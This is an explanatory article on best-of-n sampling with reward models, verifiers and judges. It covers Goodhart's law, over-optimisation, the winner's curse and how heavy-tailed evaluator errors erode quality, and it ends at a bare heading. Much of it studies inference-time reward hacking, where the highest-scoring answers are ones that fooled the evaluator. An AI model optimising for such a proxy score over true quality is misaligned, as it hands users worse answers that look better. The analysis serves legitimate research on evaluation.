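# Choosing language-model outputs by a proxy score: when it helps and when it backfires

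## Sampling several answers and keeping the highest scorer

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model answers the same question several times, an automatic evaluator scores each answer, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for it.

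Developers use an evaluator because checking answers properly is slow. A person has to look things up to find out whether a long answer is accurate, while a program can guess how good it is in almost no time by comparison. Most of what can go wrong with best-of-n comes from using that guess in place of a proper check.

### The procedure

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one of them at random. The same question therefore usually produces a different answer each time, and some of those answers are better than others. Best-of-n exploits the spread. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as an algorithm of three steps:

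1. Take a prompt (the question or instruction) and draw n answers to it from the base model, the model that does the answering. The draws are independent, so no answer influences another.
2. Give the prompt and each answer to the evaluator, which returns one number per answer. This number is the proxy score.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy score and discard the rest.

The number of samples, n, can be as small as 4. Laboratories have reported results with 64 and 256, and one experiment went up to 60,000. The compute needed to generate the answers grows in proportion to n, but the samples can be generated in parallel, so the user need not wait n times as long.

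True quality is what the user wants from an answer. Huang and colleagues treat it as a second score that is hidden from the algorithm. Depending on the task, it might be how much people would prefer the answer, or whether a piece of code passes its full set of tests. If the evaluator ranked answers exactly by true quality, drawing more of them could never hurt, and the only limit would be whether the base model ever produces a good one. Real evaluators make mistakes, which vary with the kind of evaluator.

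### What the evaluators measure

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Its developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train the model to predict the choice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs from GPT-3 models by adding a single numerical output. The training data consist only of comparisons, so the scores have no fixed zero, and adding five points to all of them wouldn't change the predictions. If one answer scores higher than another, people would probably prefer it, but the people who supplied the comparisons may not have checked the facts.

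Verifiers assess whether an answer is correct. Some are models trained on solutions marked right or wrong to estimate the chance that a new solution is right. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They measure behaviour only on those inputs. A proof checker is far stricter because it checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question the user intended.

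A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade an answer or choose between several. It is popular because it needs no training for the task. What it measures depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's tendencies.

Text metrics are the oldest of these tools. BLEU, the best-known one in machine translation, counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. Its designers built it to compare translation systems over a whole test set. A new sentence has no reference translation, so developers who use a metric to choose among candidate translations either compare the candidates with one another or use a metric that scores each candidate against the source text.

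### An invented example

Suppose a student asks whether a heavy pendulum swings faster than a light one on a string of the same length. The base model produces four answers. A reward model scores them from 0 to 10, and a physics teacher marks them on the same scale. The teacher's marks stand in for true quality.

| Answer | Proxy score | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes, it does." | 1 | 0 |
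| "No." | 4 | 6 |
| "No. For small swings the time depends on the string's length and on gravity. The mass cancels out." | 7 | 9 |
| A full page with headings, opening "Definitely not", which also states that doubling the string's length doubles the time of a swing | 8 | 4 |

Best-of-4 returns the last answer, the longest and most confident of the set. That answer starts correctly, but its claim about length is false (doubling the string multiplies the time by about 1.4), and the teacher marks it down because it would give the student a new misconception. The third answer would have been the best one to return.

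The evaluator orders four of the six possible pairs of answers correctly and gives the plainly wrong answer the lowest score. But both pairs it gets wrong include the highest-scoring answer, which is the one best-of-n always returns.

### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to target the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, apparently by the economist Charles Goodhart, many of these measures had stopped tracking income reliably by 1975, and the ones the banks had targeted did worst.

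Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. According to the blog account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, dates the conference to July 1975 and the volume to 1976 in its bibliography, and identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

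The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. OpenAI and Gao and colleagues both quote it as Goodhart's law without naming her. Hoskin had already written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996). Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, trace the familiar wording to page 308 of Strathern's article and note that she was following Hoskin. McIntyre (2000) gives the same account of its origin.

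Goodhart's law developed around people who react to being measured. Hood and Piotrowska attribute the effect at least partly to changed incentives, and they retell the story of a Soviet cartoon, "famous if perhaps apocryphal", in which a nail factory meets a production target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. In best-of-n, the base model finishes its answers before the evaluator scores any of them, and no answer changes afterwards. (Answering and scoring are less separate if the base model was already trained against a similar score, as most chat models were.) The explanation for best-of-n's failures therefore has to come from the evaluator's errors and the act of taking a maximum, not from incentives. Gao and colleagues work with a list of four kinds of Goodhart failure, and the simplest requires only random noise in the measure.

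### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" for the point at which optimizing a learned score further starts to harm the true objective. In best-of-n, increasing n past that point raises the returned answer's proxy score but lowers its true quality.

The four pendulum answers can show the pattern. Suppose the base model had produced only some of them, with every combination equally likely, and the system kept the highest scorer each time. The averages would be as follows.

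| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

Choosing between two answers is clearly better than taking the first one, but choosing among four is worse than taking the first. Someone who looked only at the middle column would conclude that the method was still working, with slowly diminishing returns.

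Over-optimisation requires true quality to fall as selection on the proxy score increases. People sometimes also apply the term to two milder outcomes, in which true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score or levels off. In both cases the extra samples bring little or no improvement and the proxy score overstates how good the answer is, but the extra selection does not leave the user worse off. To detect a decline, a researcher needs a second measure of quality that is better than the proxy.

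Huang and colleagues tested school mathematics problems with known answers and found that accuracy first rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's score kept rising. For tasks with no answer key, Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, the gold reward model, in place of a human reader, so their measure is also a proxy. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that even human preferences can fail to capture what people care about, but sets that problem aside.

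### Selection and training

Best-of-n leaves the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) unchanged, so removing the evaluator restores the original behaviour. The other common way to use a proxy score is to train against it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training takes a lot of computation once and little per question afterwards, while selection requires generating n answers to every question. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 answers from one model still beat a model trained by reinforcement learning, though OpenAI suspects this was partly because 64 attempts meant visiting many more websites. Even choosing the best of 4 gave a significant boost in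 human preference. Training can move a model's output much further from the base model's, however. OpenAI estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to move it as far as its reinforcement learning typically did before true quality began to drop. Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation with both methods, but it arises differently in each, so results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

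### Where developers use selection

*Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through each question many times independently, and researchers then picked an answer without knowing the right one. The methods for picking were to take the most common answer, ask another language model to check the work, or use a learned scoring function. With the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The scoring model kept improving the result beyond the point where majority voting levelled off. Anthropic did not offer the method in the product at the time, so customers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not have got this result.

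Majority voting resembles best-of-n but needs no proxy score. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) recommends it as a better use of computation than extending a single chain of reasoning, because accuracy does not rise steadily as the chain gets longer. Voting works when answers are short enough to match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Open-ended writing needs some kind of evaluator instead, because no two essays are identical.

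Coding systems rely on tests to choose among candidates. *CodeMonkeys*, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, tackles SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. For each issue, the model generates ten candidate edits, each with its own test script. The three edits that pass the most tests go forward, and the model chooses among them in a final run. The system resolved 57.7% of the issues in the benchmark's Verified subset. Because the model writes both the edits and the tests, if it misreads an issue, the tests may contain the same mistake.

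The coding-tool company Trae described a similar system around Claude 3.7. The system runs regression tests on each candidate patch to check that old features still work, and discards the patches that fail. Trae acknowledges that a correct patch can fail some of these tests, but uses them because patches that pass them all are more likely to be correct. If every candidate fails, the system keeps them all. A selector program then groups identical patches and favours the largest group, so the final choice is closer to a vote than to a score.

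Anthropic appears to have combined both ideas for the Claude 4 models later in 2025. In meetpateltech's thread *Claude 4* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter quotes Anthropic's announcement that it used "an internal scoring model to select the best candidate" from the attempts left after others were discarded. The commenter complains that the announcement gave neither the number of attempts nor the basis of the scoring. The complaint is fair for any best-of-n result, because without n a reader cannot tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the selection.

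Products now use parallel sampling too, but not always as best-of-n. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering, so the final answer may not match any of the original samples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists a February 2026 score of 84.6% for the mode on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

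Developers also use this method to prepare training data. They sample many answers to each prompt, keep those that score highest or pass a check, and train a model on them. Huang and colleagues say that best-of-n and similar methods are widely used throughout the later training stages of leading models, and cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek among others. They make this claim in an introduction, without a survey, so it gives little idea of how selective laboratories are at this stage. Filtering also makes selection harder to separate from training, because the next model learns from any answer kept through the evaluator's error.

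## What taking the highest score does to the output

Whether an extra sample helps or hurts depends on how good the answers are at each level of the evaluator's ranking. An answer's quantile u is the probability that another answer sampled from the base model for the same prompt would get a lower proxy score, so an answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would write. The quality curve Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at quantile u. The curve never falls if the evaluator is perfect, and it is flat if the evaluator's scores are unrelated to quality.

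### Where the winner stands in the line

A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the line, so it lands below position u with probability u. The winner of a best-of-n draw lies below u only if all n answers do. The draws are independent, so the probability of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's position, n·u^(n−1), and averaging the quality curve with that density gives the expected true quality of the returned answer:

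V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity and calls it standard. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent for a finite list of possible answers. The probability that best-of-n returns a given answer is the probability that all n draws score no higher than it, minus the probability that all n score lower. The integral assumes that no two answers tie. If some do, and the system breaks ties at random, the identity still holds if Q is set to its average within each tied group. For a set of prompts, the same formula applies to the average of their quality curves.

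At n = 1 the density is flat and V(1) is the base model's average quality. As n grows, the density concentrates at the right-hand end. The winner's average position is n/(n+1), which is 0.8 for four samples and about 0.985 for 64. At n = 64, about 47% of winners (1 − 0.99^64) lie above the 99th percentile, compared with 1% of single answers. As n grows without limit, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the right-hand end. So the quality of a best-of-64 system depends mostly on answers that the base model rarely writes, and a test of the evaluator on ordinary answers will include few of them.

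The fraction n/(n+1) is also the chance that the highest-scoring of n answers outscores a fresh answer from the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that this is an upper limit, because ties can lower the chance. If the same evaluator picks the answers and judges the comparison, a best-of-64 system can beat its own base model about 98% of the time however quality changes, so a high win rate of this kind is not evidence of better answers.

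The formula uses only each answer's rank, not its score. Doubling every score, taking logarithms of positive scores or rescaling all scores to lie between 0 and 1 leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same answer. This suits reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero. It also means that best-of-n treats an answer that wins narrowly the same as one that wins by a large margin.

### A quality curve that breaks near the top

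Suppose an evaluator ranks the lower 95% of answers perfectly, so that Q(u) = u up to u = 0.95. The top 5% are answers that fooled it, and their true quality is only 0.2. The integral then has two parts, one for winners from the sound region and one for winners from the bad one:

V(n) = n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1) + 0.2 · (1 − 0.95^n)

| n | Winner's average position | Winners from the bad top 5% | True quality V(n) |
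| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 23% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.23 |

Quality peaks at five samples. From n = 20 onwards, the selected answer is worse on average than a random one, and V(n) falls towards 0.2 as n increases further. The selected answer's position in the ranking still rises with each increase in n, as it necessarily does when the highest score is taken.

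This evaluator is good by most standards. If every answer has exactly the quality that the curve gives for its position, the evaluator orders about 92% of random pairs correctly. But almost all the pairs it gets wrong include one answer from the top 5%, and at n = 64 nearly every winner comes from that 5%.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built a defect of this kind into an experiment. They had Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, write 60,000 responses to a single prompt from a summarisation dataset, and scored the responses with a trained reward model. They defined true quality as equal to this proxy score except among the top-scoring responses (the top 5% in one version), where they made quality fall as the score rose. True quality under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased. Because the researchers added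 the defect themselves, the experiment shows what such a defect does but not how often real evaluators have one. If real quality does fall at the highest scores, the cause lies in the evaluator's errors.

### What one more sample is worth

A further sample changes the result only if it outscores the best answer so far, which happens with probability 1/(n+1). When it does, the winner jumps up the line, and true quality changes by however much Q rises or falls over the stretch it jumps across. The winner crosses a given position u if the old best was below u, which has probability u^n, and the newcomer lands above it, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up these crossings gives the second identity that Gui and colleagues prove:

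V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in the quality curve at position u, including any sudden jumps. The weight u^n·(1 − u) is small at the low end, because the highest score so far is almost never there, and zero at the very top, because no new answer can score higher. It peaks at u = n/(n+1), which is close to 1 − 1/n, and the peak is roughly 1/n wide. With 20 answers, the effect of adding another therefore depends mainly on how Q changes around the 95th percentile, and almost not at all on how it changes near the median.

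In the worked example, the second sample adds 0.165 by raising the winner's score within the sound part of the curve and loses 0.036 by sometimes pushing it past the break at 0.95. The sixth sample adds only 0.023, because the winner is already high in the sound part, but still loses 0.029, so it does net harm. The peak comes long before n = 20 because the curve drops so far at the break, from 0.95 to 0.2, that even a modest chance of crossing it outweighs the remaining gains.

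### Which shapes V(n) can have

Khalaf and colleagues list four courses that true quality can take as selection gets stronger:

- It improves steadily.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It declines from the start.

Measurements by Gui and colleagues on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, show two of the harmful patterns. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With another reward model, Starling-7B, the share declined from the first extra sample and lost 16.5 points. Someone looking only for a peak followed by a fall would miss the Starling case.

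Khalaf and colleagues tell the four courses apart by the slope of the quality curve at its two ends. If the curve rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, quality should rise and then fall. This test is not reliable for best-of-n, which starts at n = 1, where every position already has equal weight. For example, if the curve rises over the lowest tenth of scores and falls over the rest, then by this test quality should rise and then fall, but it falls with the second sample and with every later one.

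Their main theorem is a stronger claim. It holds that V has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, so that the four courses are the only ones possible. As stated in the 2025 version of the paper, this is false. Let Q be 0 up to u = 0.5, then 1 up to 0.9, then 0 up to 0.9999, and 1 above that. This curve is bounded and never negative, and the integral gives

V(n) = 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.9999^n.

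V changes direction twice as n grows. It rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 3, falls to about 0.008 at n = 66, then climbs to 0.10 at n = 1,000 and 0.63 at n = 10,000.

One step of the proof is flawed. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of V as an average of a function of the winner's position, observe that this function changes sign once, and apply a theorem by Samuel Karlin to conclude that the slope changes sign at most once as n varies. Karlin's theorem requires the function to stay fixed as n varies, but their function contains n.

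Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, in which V has no more turning points than Q and may have fewer. If Q has a single peak, so does V, though V's peak may be at n = 1. The argument follows Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes. The four-step curve above changes direction twice, from rising to falling and back to rising, and V keeps both changes.

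That curve is contrived, and nobody needs to expect an evaluator that fails on the top tenth of answers and recovers for the top one in 10,000. But several bends can arise in a more ordinary way. Gui and colleagues point out that a set of prompts may contain an easy group whose quality peaks early in the ranking and a hard group whose quality peaks late. Each group's curve then has one peak and the average of the two may have more. The practical consequence concerns developers who raise n until quality first drops and stop there. If Q has a single peak they have found the best n, and otherwise they may not have. (Choosing n from data brings in sampling error as well, which is a problem for the selection rule.)

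Even if it were true, Khalaf and colleagues' theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" would not prove the claim in their abstract that the rise and fall is an inevitable property of best-of-n and related methods. The theorem limits the number of turning points, but there could still be none, and steady improvement is the first of the four courses they list. The measurements don't suggest inevitability either, at least at moderate n. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than the average answer in only six of those combinations.

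### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often plot quality against the distance between the distribution of selected answers and the base model's distribution, rather than against n, so that they can compare best-of-n with training. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

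For best-of-n the calculation takes two lines. Selection multiplies the density at position u by n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that is log n + (n−1)·log u, and the average of log u over winners is −1/n. The result is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

OpenAI offers an intuition for the first term. If the method returned a random answer from the top 1/n of answers ranked by score, each of those answers would become n times likelier and the divergence would be exactly log n. In practice, the highest-scoring sample sometimes falls below the top 1/n, which reduces the divergence by a little under one nat.

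The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Doubling the number of samples never adds more than 0.69 nats. Because of this slow growth, OpenAI estimated that it would take 60,000 samples to match the roughly 10 nats that its reinforcement learning typically covered.

The formula does not depend on the evaluator. At n = 64, a flawless evaluator and the broken one in the worked example both move the output by 3.17 nats, but true quality is 0.98 with the flawless evaluator and 0.23 with the broken one. An evaluator that assigned each possible text its own arbitrary fixed score would also move the output by 3.17 nats. The divergence measures how much selection took place, not whether it improved Q.

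Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model equals log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. Their smallest example is a model with two equally likely outputs and an evaluator that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The preferred output's probability can at most double, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

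The discrepancy arises because the formula treats each position in the line as a different answer. An output with probability one half fills half the line. As n grows, the winning position moves further up within that half, and the formula counts this movement even though the user receives the same text. OpenAI's post rules this out by requiring that no single answer have a positive probability. Language models never meet that condition exactly, because the number of texts up to a given length is finite.

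Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For long answers, δ is tiny. If δ is one in a million and n = 64, the error is at most about 0.008 nats. The formula is therefore accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. Samples of multiple-choice letters, yes-or-no answers or short numerical answers usually do contain repeats, so a plot that uses the formula exaggerates how far the output has moved. This stretches the horizontal axis but does not change the quality measured at each n.

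### Past the largest n tested

OpenAI describes a way to measure V(n) for every n up to K from one pool of K answers, without running best-of-n separately for each n. The researcher records the proxy score and true quality of each answer, then works out how often each would be selected if n of the K were drawn at random. The answer ranked j from the bottom by proxy score is selected when it is among the n and the other n−1 all come from the j−1 answers below it. For the four pendulum answers and n = 2, the selection probabilities from lowest score to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the answers' true qualities by these probabilities gives the average of 6.

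It gives no information beyond K, and extrapolating a smooth rising curve by eye or by formula is not safe. Suppose an evaluator is flawless, with Q(u) = u, except that the answers it scores in the top one in 10,000 are worthless.

| n | True quality, flawless evaluator | True quality, top 1 in 10,000 worthless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.978 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
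| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.368 |

Up to n = 64 both columns rise at every step and differ by less than one percentage point, a difference that a test on a few hundred prompts could easily miss. The second column peaks near n = 100 and then collapses. Gui and colleagues show that if two quality curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of true quality. A defect in the top δ is therefore almost undetectable until n approaches 1/δ. They conclude that for any curve measured up to some K, however closely, another quality curve fits the measurements equally well but brings V back down to the base model's average at larger n.

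The same goes for a falling curve. Someone who tested the four-step example only up to n = 66 would have seen quality drop almost to zero and could not have predicted from those results that it recovers at larger n.

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for verifiers that check whether answers are right. They derive it from the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers it accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. Results at large n depend on the strictest end of that curve, and results at small n reveal little about it. They find that results with little computation generally cannot predict results with a lot, and experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems supported this. The finding also covers sampling until an answer clears a score threshold,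 which they call rejection sampling, although OpenAI uses that name for best-of-n.

A system with an imperfect verifier can fall far short of one with a perfect verifier, even if drawing more samples never lowers quality. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, in a system that returns a random accepted answer. With n samples, the success rate falls short of what the same verifier would achieve without false positives by at most n times the average false-positive rate, so false positives do little harm when n is small. For example, if the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, the system succeeds 9.2% of the time with ten samples, against 9.6% with a perfect verifier. With a thousand samples, a perfect verifier would bring success to nearly 100%, but the imperfect one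 levels off at 50% because about half the answers it accepts are wrong.

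## How a score and true quality come apart

An evaluator's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus an error. Best-of-n returns the answer with the largest total, so it favours good answers and also answers that the evaluator happens to overrate. How much the user gets of each depends on how large the errors can be and on whether they have anything to do with quality. (Adding quality and error requires a common scale, but because best-of-n depends only on ranks, any increasing rescaling that provides one will do.)

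*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures into four kinds. They imagine a decision-maker who cannot measure the real goal and keeps only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

- Regressional failure: the proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal failure: selection reaches options unlike those on which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal, and the link no longer holds there.
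- Causal failure: the decision-maker acts to raise the proxy, and the action itself breaks the link.
- Adversarial failure: someone with other aims takes advantage of the decision-maker's reliance on the proxy.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, while causal failure requires an intervention and adversarial failure requires a second party. The four often occur together. The paper contains definitions and small models but no measurements, so it doesn't show how common each kind is. The mathematics is most developed for noise, because there the error can be independent of quality.

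### Noise and the winner's curse

Gao and colleagues give a formula for what a noisy score is worth. If an answer scores s, its expected quality is

E[quality | s] = a + (s − a − b) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where a is the average quality and b the average error. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so an answer that scores ten points above average is, in expectation, less than ten points better than average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. The formula is exact if quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves). It is approximately right if quality is normal and the error stays within a narrow band.

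Suppose quality and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, and n = 16. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is about 2.50. Half of that is quality and half is error, so the winner's expected quality is only about 1.25.

| n | Average winning score | Average true quality | True quality with a perfect evaluator |
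| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In every row, the noisy evaluator achieves 71% of the perfect evaluator's gain, which matches the 0.71 correlation between score and quality. In the normal model, the gain from selection always equals the perfect evaluator's gain multiplied by this correlation. This kind of noise therefore reduces the value of every sample by the same proportion, and the only reason to stop at a particular n is the compute that more samples would take.

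The error averages zero over all answers but 1.25 over the winners of best-of-16, because an answer with a positive error is more likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions. If several companies bid on an oil field based on their own estimates of its value, the winner has probably overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Similarly, the winning score in best-of-n overstates the winner's quality, and the overstatement grows with n. The highest scorer is still the best choice in the normal model, because it has the highest expected quality.

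*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes noise as apparently the easiest of the four failures to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. This correction is the shrinkage formula, which replaces the score of 2.50 with an estimate of 1.25. If the error has the same variance for every answer, shrinkage improves the estimates but leaves the answers in the same order, so the choice doesn't change. Shrinkage can change the choice if some scores are known to be less reliable than others. For example, if quality has mean 0 and variance 1, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of one third has an expected quality of 1.5. Best-of-n picks the first answer because its raw score is higher.

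Normal noise makes the gains smaller but never negative, even when quality itself is not normal. Gui and colleagues show that with independent normal error, expected quality rises with the score at a rate of

Var(quality | s) / Var(error).

A variance cannot be negative, so the quality curve never falls, and neither does V(n). The same is true of any error distribution whose density has a logarithm that never curves upwards, such as the uniform distribution or the Laplace distribution, which has a pointed peak and exponentially falling tails. For any other error distribution, Gui and colleagues can find a case with just two levels of quality in which, over some range of scores, a higher score means a worse answer.

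Gao and colleagues found that gold scores did fall after a peak. They conclude that either their noise violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of failure caused the fall.

A weak correlation between score and quality among the top answers does not show that selection has become harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) judge a score by its correlation with quality among the options in the top fraction α. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, and a strong one if it turns negative. With normal noise, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. In the example above, it is 0.71 over all answers and about 0.30 within the top 1%, where the scores are so close together that the differences between them are mostly noise. Quality still rises with n throughout.

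### How the error's tail sets the limit

The normal model puts no upper limit on quality, but real quality usually has one, since a program cannot be better than correct. When quality is limited, an extremely high score must be mostly error, and the result at large n depends on how good the answers with such scores tend to be.

Suppose a base model answers correctly half the time, a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0, and the score is quality plus error. An answer that scores 10 has an error of 9 if it is correct and 10 if it is wrong. The chance that it is correct therefore depends on how much more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the smaller error is about 13,000 times as likely. Under a Laplace distribution with scale 1, it is 2.7 times as likely, and the ratio is the same for errors of 99 and 100.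 Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example of a heavy tail, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and the ratio shrinks towards 1 as the errors grow.

| Score | Chance of being correct, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
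| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded quality and independent error. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the upper tail. As n grows, V(n) approaches

m(λ) = E[R · e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)],

where R is the quality of a random answer from the base model. For normal errors λ is infinite and the limit is the best possible quality. For Laplace errors λ is a positive constant, and the limit lies between the base model's average and the best. For heavy-tailed errors λ is zero, and the limit is the base model's average, so in the limit all those samples have bought nothing.

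Normally distributed errors are the favourable case, but the chosen output's quality still approaches its ceiling slowly as n grows. If quality is spread evenly over a range, the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n). Once n is large, halving that gap requires raising n to the fourth power.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the plateau separately, for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. If the error averages 0.25, expected quality levels off at 0.77, the same value that m(λ) gives. The plateau starts at a score of 1, the highest possible quality. Any further points must come from error, and because the exponential distribution is memoryless, how far a score exceeds 1 gives no information about the answer's quality. About a quarter of the answers score above 1, so 99% of best-of-16 winners are on the plateau.

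With heavy-tailed errors, quality rises, peaks and then falls as n grows, so these errors can explain over-optimisation even when error and quality are unrelated. For the half-correct base model with t-distributed errors, Gui and colleagues computed that the best n was 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. Tripling the noise barely changed these values. The shape of the tail largely determines the n at which quality peaks, and the amount of noise largely determines how high the peak is.

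They also simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates in each of many conditions, with correlations between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. With evenly spread quality and t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the quality of the chosen candidate peaked and then fell as the number of candidates, n, grew. This happened at every correlation, including 0.95, though higher correlations delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality did not fall up to n = 512. It still returns to the base average in the limit, but too slowly for the simulation to show.

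For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm, where ρ is the correlation between the score and true quality. For ρ = 0.9 this means keeping at least the top 49%, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict for best-of-n in general. In the half-correct example with three degrees of freedom, the correlation is below 0.3, so no selection is allowed under the rule, yet choosing from 11 samples is better than taking one.

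A small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to change the limit of V(n). If 999 scores in 1,000 have a normal error and the other has a heavy-tailed error, nearly all of the most extreme scores will be ones with heavy-tailed errors, and V(n) eventually returns to the base average. This return happens at a larger n when heavy-tailed errors are rarer.

If a score's errors are independent of true quality, they can erase the benefit of selection, but they cannot make the selected answer worse on average than a random one, however heavy-tailed the errors are. If one answer were better and everything else, including the errors, stayed the same, its score would be higher and its chance of being selected could not be lower. Better answers are therefore selected at least as often as worse ones, so the average quality of selected answers is at least the base model's. If best-of-n performs worse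 than the base model by more than sampling error, the evaluator's errors must depend on quality, as Starling-7B's apparently did on programming problems.

### Heavy tails under a limit on divergence

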